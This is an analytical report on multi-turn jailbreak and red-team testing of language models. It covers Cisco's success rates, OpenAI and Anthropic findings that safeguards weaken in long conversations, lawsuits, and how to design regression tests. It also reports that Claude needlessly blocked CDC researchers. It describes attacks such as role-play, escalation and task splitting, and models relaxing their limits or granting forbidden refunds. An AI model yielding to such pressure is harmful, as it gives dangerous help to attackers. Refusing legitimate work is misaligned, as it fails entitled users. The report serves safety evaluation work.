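In July 2026, Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* described a demonstration in which Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also included the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%", a figure from a separate test that Conley and Chang published in May 2026 as *Proprietary Problems*. The figure covers every kind of harm in that test and is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, which was not used in the demonstration.

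Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are the success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
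| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The 88.30% is a share of attacks, not conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation, and Cisco's report doesn't explain how the two units relate. The share of Nova 2 Lite's conversations containing a successful attack could be about 8% if the successes all fell in the same few conversations, or about 38% if each fell in a different one.

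The attacker could adapt its messages from turn to turn, but Conley and Chang don't say whether a person or a model wrote them, how many turns the attacker was allowed, or who or what judged the results. They took the success labels from an existing dataset and considered the mix of automated and human review behind them outside their scope. Cisco's earlier study of open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), used one model as the attacker and another as the judge, and warned of false positives and negatives. The 2026 test may have worked the same way.

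The gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Conley and Chang sort the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks into different lists of topics and don't say that the two sets pursue the same goals. A difference in goals might explain why all three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The comparison between the two Grok rows is better controlled, because they used the same model and attacks. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn success rate by about half.

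Gradual escalation was the least effective of the five attack strategies reported, with an average success rate of 20.04%, while role-play was the most effective at 29.89%. But within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco's researchers wrote or selected the attacks behind these figures, partly by choosing prompts with high success rates, so none of the figures describes what users do. Conley and Chang warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally add. Some filtering may have remained, because certain cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note in their account of Cisco's public leaderboard.

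Cisco has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a security product called AI Defense. In its blog post about the test, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and says that the findings inform products like its own. This interest is a reason to want the missing details about the attacker and the judge, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Constantin's article describes two cases of real use. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Attack success rates don't count unnecessary refusals like that one.

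### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

The clearest statement from a developer comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

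OpenAI's admission is valuable evidence because the company can see real conversations and had little to gain from making it. However, the company gave no figures, so readers can't tell how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears, or how often it does.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. A test that sends every message to one fixed model would not measure the effect of such routing.

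OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI based the test conversations on real situations and chose them because the models were likely to fail. It doesn't say whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies, the share of long conversations with at least one failure could be much higher than the share of replies that fail.

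According to estimates from real traffic in the same publication, about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI later reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work*, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people.

OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards on self-harm and suicide had become 65% less common. It didn't publish the rate before or after the change, or break the estimate down by conversation length. The figures suggest that ChatGPT improved overall, but they don't show whether it still got worse as real conversations went on.

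OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers risks that become clear only across several chats. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. These summaries address the weakness that task splitting exploits, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, the field in which Talos found people splitting their work.

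In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe. The conversations simulated high-risk situations, so these are test results rather than observations of real use.

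No public study of real chat logs appears to report failures by conversation length. In their review of chatbot harms, Salmani and Lewis describe the real-world evidence as largely qualitative, legal or journalistic.

### Lawsuits and case reports

Much of that evidence concerns people in distress. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis describe a lawsuit about an adolescent who reportedly formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and later died by suicide. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes encouraged suicidal thoughts. In another reported case, a man died after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza.

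A lawsuit against OpenAI concerning a teenager named Adam Raine counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made, according to the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025). The count alone doesn't show how many replies were unsafe, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

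These allegations and case reports don't establish that a chatbot caused a death, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. They also cannot show how common such cases are, because each became public only after something terrible had happened, and nobody has counted the similar conversations that ended without harm or in which the chatbot helped.

This evidence doesn't establish Salmani and Lewis's claim that the harmful response in such cases is rarely the first. The cases involved weeks or months of contact, but the length of contact doesn't show when the first unsafe reply came. Long contact may also be partly a result of distress, since a person in crisis may spend more time talking to a chatbot. Another of their examples, an eating-disorder chatbot called Tessa, followed written rules and was not a language model.

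The cases describe conversations that attack tests may not represent. The user isn't trying to defeat a safeguard and may not want a prohibited answer. They may come back every day and put little pressure on the model in any single message. The simulated patients and companion users described earlier are closer to this, but their designers wanted them to provoke a violation, and their conversations lasted 20 turns at most.

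### What complete logs would add

To find out whether long conversations are riskier in practice, researchers need to count the conversations that went well in addition to those that failed. Suppose the shop searches 100,000 real chats and finds 40 forbidden refunds. These numbers are invented:

| Chats | Number | Average length | Forbidden refunds | Refunds per chat | Refunds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
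| Short | 98,000 | 3 turns | 30 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Long | 2,000 | 25 turns | 10 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Forbidden refunds were about 16 times as common per chat in long chats as in short ones. They were only twice as common per turn, so most of the difference comes from the extra turns. Three-quarters of the 40 forbidden refunds happened in short chats, so someone who saw only those failures would wrongly conclude that short chats were the main problem.

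Even the last column doesn't show that the assistant weakened, because it combines the early and late turns of long chats. The shop would need to calculate the hazard at each turn, and to allow for the possibility that customers still asking at turn 25 were more persuasive from the start.

With failures this rare, false alarms could again outnumber real failures, a problem OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October 2025 figures. People would need to review a sample of the flagged chats, as well as a sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

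If the logs also linked each customer's chats, researchers could look for tasks split across sessions. A company can normally link chats only within its own service, so it can't follow a user who moves to a competitor's model. Logs from the user's computer may contain records from several assistants, so they can reveal such a move, as Talos's did.

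## How discovery and repeatable testing are combined

A team that learns of a failure, whether from a log or a red-teamer, has to fix it and make sure it stays fixed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a two-stage procedure. In exploration, people or automated attackers search for messages and patterns of interaction that make the system break its rules. In consolidation, the team sorts the successful attacks, turns some of them into reproducible cases and adds them to a frozen set of tests. Software engineers call these regression tests because they detect when an old fault returns.

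### From a discovered failure to a stored test

In the automated run described earlier, the shop's assistant refunded the 45-day-old kettle after the customer falsely reported a late parcel. The shop could turn that failure into a stored test as follows:

1. Save the whole conversation, along with the model version, the assistant's instructions, the order records and the tools it could use.
2. Send the same messages in 20 new chats and count how often the assistant pays.
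3. Write variants that change the product, the wording or the unverified claim, and have a person check that each one still asks for something forbidden.
4. Add controls in which the customer is entitled to help or applies no pressure.
5. Use the shop's records to decide whether each run passed.

| Version | Delivery record | Customer's messages | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | On time | Reports a late parcel and asks for the waiver | No refund |
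| Variant | On time | Says a manager has already agreed | No refund |
| Harmless control | Late | Same as the original | Case goes to a supervisor |
| No-pressure control | On time | Asks four questions about repairs | Repair offered, no refund |

The harmless control uses exactly the same messages as the original, so an assistant can pass both tests only by checking the delivery record.

Repeating the attack before storing it helps avoid a false appearance of improvement. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 different messages and the assistant has a 5% chance of failing on each. About 50 will succeed. If the team stores those 50 and reruns them once on the same assistant, only about two or three will succeed again, and the assistant will seem far safer although it hasn't changed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) similarly warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*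 that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest basing any benchmark on repeated runs.

Conversations are harder to store as repeatable tests than single messages. If the team keeps only the customer's messages, some may refer to things the new model never said. If it also keeps the old replies, every model continues from the same conversation, but that conversation includes replies the model might not have written. The team can also store a description of the customer's aims and tactics and have a model play the customer. This keeps the conversation coherent, but the pressure varies from run to run.

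Zhou recommends rerunning the frozen test set after a change of model, prompt template or retrieval method, or a major update to the documents the assistant consults. The team checks the new replies for broken rules and weaker refusals, so they don't have to match the old ones word for word. A change of model provider might require the full set and fresh red-teaming, while a small change of wording might require only part of the set.

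The framework sets no pass marks, so the shop would have to choose its own. Zhou has also not evaluated the framework across several organisations. A clean result can be weak evidence. If the assistant refuses in all 20 reruns, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. Even a reliable pass covers only known attacks, so exploration has to continue.

### Multi-turn tests before release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, followed by new rounds of automated red-teaming. One fixed test set contains prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower refusal rates on this set are therefore expected. For the same reason, the set probably exaggerates how much the new model has improved. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used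 to generate training data, so the set also tests whether the training works against unfamiliar attacks.

These are the main multi-turn tests that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their 2026 cards:

| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Stated limit | How replies are judged | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | Automated attackers that adapt to the replies | No number of turns | By whether they could meaningfully help someone cause harm | By number of attempts |
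| Anthropic, harmful conversations | Claude Opus 4.6, following an expert's description of the user | No number of turns | With a separate rubric for each kind of risk | Share of conversations appropriate throughout |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | An automated attacker that can rewind the conversation | 400 calls to the target | By an automated check that the attack achieved its goal | Attack success rate |

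None of these tests reports results by turn. OpenAI counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This measures how well the model withstands repeated attacks, but not whether it becomes more likely to give unsafe help as a conversation continues.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the tests of harmful conversations. In the tests on suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of multi-turn conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the multi-turn figure rose to 94%.

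The drop from 99.3% to 60% doesn't show that the model became more likely to fail as the conversation went on, because the two tests use different cases and a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. The constant 5% hazard per turn in the earlier example would also leave 60% of conversations without a failure after ten turns. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points either way, about what a sample of 50 conversations would give, so even a breakdown by turn would be imprecise.

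Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second pattern is direct evidence that the model's limits can weaken within a conversation, although Anthropic gives no rate for it and says that neither pattern was pervasive.

Outside testers add attacks the developer may not have planned. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that one firm spent roughly 100 hours on a set of cybersecurity tasks and completed one of them with prompts tailored to that task. Another firm's automated attacker completed none in 150 attempts per task. The two firms' efforts aren't comparable in size, but the automated search alone would have missed that failure.

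In later tests of Fable 5.1, outside testers hid the overall objective from the model and asked it for harmless-looking pieces of the task. Talos found this kind of task splitting in real logs. Four of ten sessions eventually produced a working exploit, each with the help of a second, weaker model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its list of suitable methods includes red-teaming but doesn't specify how long a conversation should be. A developer could reasonably read "state of the art" as including multi-turn tests, since the leading laboratories already run them.

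### Shared tools

With shared software, teams don't have to build the attacker, the judge and the record-keeping for each test. Two widely used examples are PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, and Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) describes PyRIT as a runner for modular attack scripts, whereas Petri also provides a controlled environment with tools the target can call. In the shop's case, a simulated refund tool could record that the assistant tried to issue a refund, but no money would move.

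Using such software doesn't guarantee the same result. Dou and Yang ran the Crescendo attack on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 200 harmful goals and turn budget in two systems. It succeeded on 87.5% of goals in PyRIT and 91.0% in AJAR, their own system built on Petri. The difference in success rates could easily be due to chance, but the outcome differed on 37 goals. The attack succeeded on 22 of these only in AJAR and on the other 15 only in PyRIT. A team that moves its stored tests to new software should therefore rerun them on the old model too, so that it doesn't mistake an effect of the software for a change in the model.

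The target's tools had a larger effect. When Dou and Yang gave the target simulated tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and X-Teaming's from 76.0% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, so a test that only lets it chat may overestimate or underestimate its risk.

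### Coverage as an objective

An attacker that maximises its number of successes has a reason to keep exploiting the first weakness it finds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead required a search to produce varied prompts and to find failures in most of six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. With k categories, they define coverage as

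C = (number of categories with at least one failure above a set score) / k

If the shop has four rules and an attacker finds 50 ways to break the refund rule but none to break the others, its coverage is 1/4. An attacker that finds one way to break each of three rules has coverage of 3/4.

The full method found 47 confirmed weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B within a limit of 1,000 prompts, across all six categories. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44, but in only two categories. Without the diversity requirement, it found 39 in four categories, and the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to six.

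Experts then scored each weakness from 1 to 10 on four qualities, which Wei and colleagues combined as

score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Breadth means how easily similar prompts trigger the same failure. A serious weakness that scores 9 for severity but 2 each for breadth, novelty and reproducibility gets 4.8 overall, while a moderate one that scores 6 on everything gets 6. The overall score helps a team decide which findings to store first, but the shop might still choose the serious weakness over the moderate one.

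Under this definition of coverage, a category counts only if the attacker finds a failure in it, so a thorough search of a model that never leaks data would score lower than the same search of a model that does. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made in each category as well as how many succeeded.

Covering all of these categories also wouldn't show that a test covers gradual pressure. Wei and colleagues score single prompts and their replies, so their scores don't measure persistence, adaptation or accumulation. A team could send the shop's assistant a false claim of authority, a role-play, an emotional appeal and 20 other kinds of attack, each in one message, and never learn what happens when a customer asks again. But a single false claim can test gradual pressure if the team spreads it over several turns and varies the four parts separately.

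### What each method covers

The entries below describe typical published tests, and individual designs differ.

| | Human red-teaming | Automated attackers | Fixed-schedule stress tests | Adaptive simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Common, at the tester's own pace | Central to most designs | Only if the schedule includes it | Common, through instructions to press harder |
| Adaptation | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
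| Length | Varies with the tester; 25 turns in one published case | Usually capped at 5 to 15 turns, and often over sooner | Set in advance; 3 to 20 turns in the dialogue tests above | 7 to 51 turns in the longest runs above |
| Behaviour after a failure | Seldom measured | Seldom measured, since most stop at the first success | Measurable if the schedule continues | Measurable if the conversation continues |
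| Repeatability | Low | Moderate, since the program is the same but the messages vary | High, since the user's messages are the same | Moderate, and dependent on the model that plays the user |
| No-pressure controls | Rare | Rare | Easy to add but often missing | Easy to add but often missing |

An automated attacker and an adaptive simulated user may run on the same model, but they differ mainly in purpose. The attacker looks for any route to a forbidden result, while the simulated user plays a particular person under set conditions.

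### Dividing 1,000 conversations

Suppose the shop can afford 1,000 test conversations before it launches a new assistant. One sensible division would be:

| Method | Conversations | Design | What the shop would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 100 | Testers try to break any rule, with 15 minutes per conversation | Which weaknesses nobody had thought of |
| Automated attackers | 200 | 20 forbidden outcomes, ten conversations each | Which outcomes an attacker can obtain within ten tries |
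| Fixed-schedule stress tests | 500 | 200 with pressure, 200 of the same length without it, and 100 with pressure from customers who are owed a refund | How much the pressure changes the assistant's decisions, and whether it turns away customers with a valid claim |
| Adaptive simulated users | 200 | 100 who press for a refund and 100 who only talk about the kettle, for 20 turns each | When failures begin and whether the assistant recovers |

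Human testers and automated attackers should run their 300 conversations first, because their confirmed findings can supply the pressure used in the other 700. The human testers' share is small because it already takes them 25 hours. A team that had thoroughly tested an earlier version could use some of the first 300 conversations for its stored tests instead.

The fixed-schedule tests get the largest share because they compare two rates, and detecting a small difference takes many conversations. If the assistant wrongly pays in 20 of the 200 conversations with pressure and 8 of the 200 without it, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. With 100 conversations in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 13, so the shop couldn't rule out that the pressure had no effect.

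The simulated users continue for all 20 turns even after a forbidden refund, so the shop can measure recovery as well as the turn of the first failure. With the same constant 5% hazard, about 40 of the 100 customers who press for a refund would get one in the first ten turns, and another 24 would in the last ten. If ten succeeded in the first half and 50 in the second, the assistant would probably be becoming more likely to grant forbidden refunds as the conversation went on, unless the simulated customers had started to press harder.
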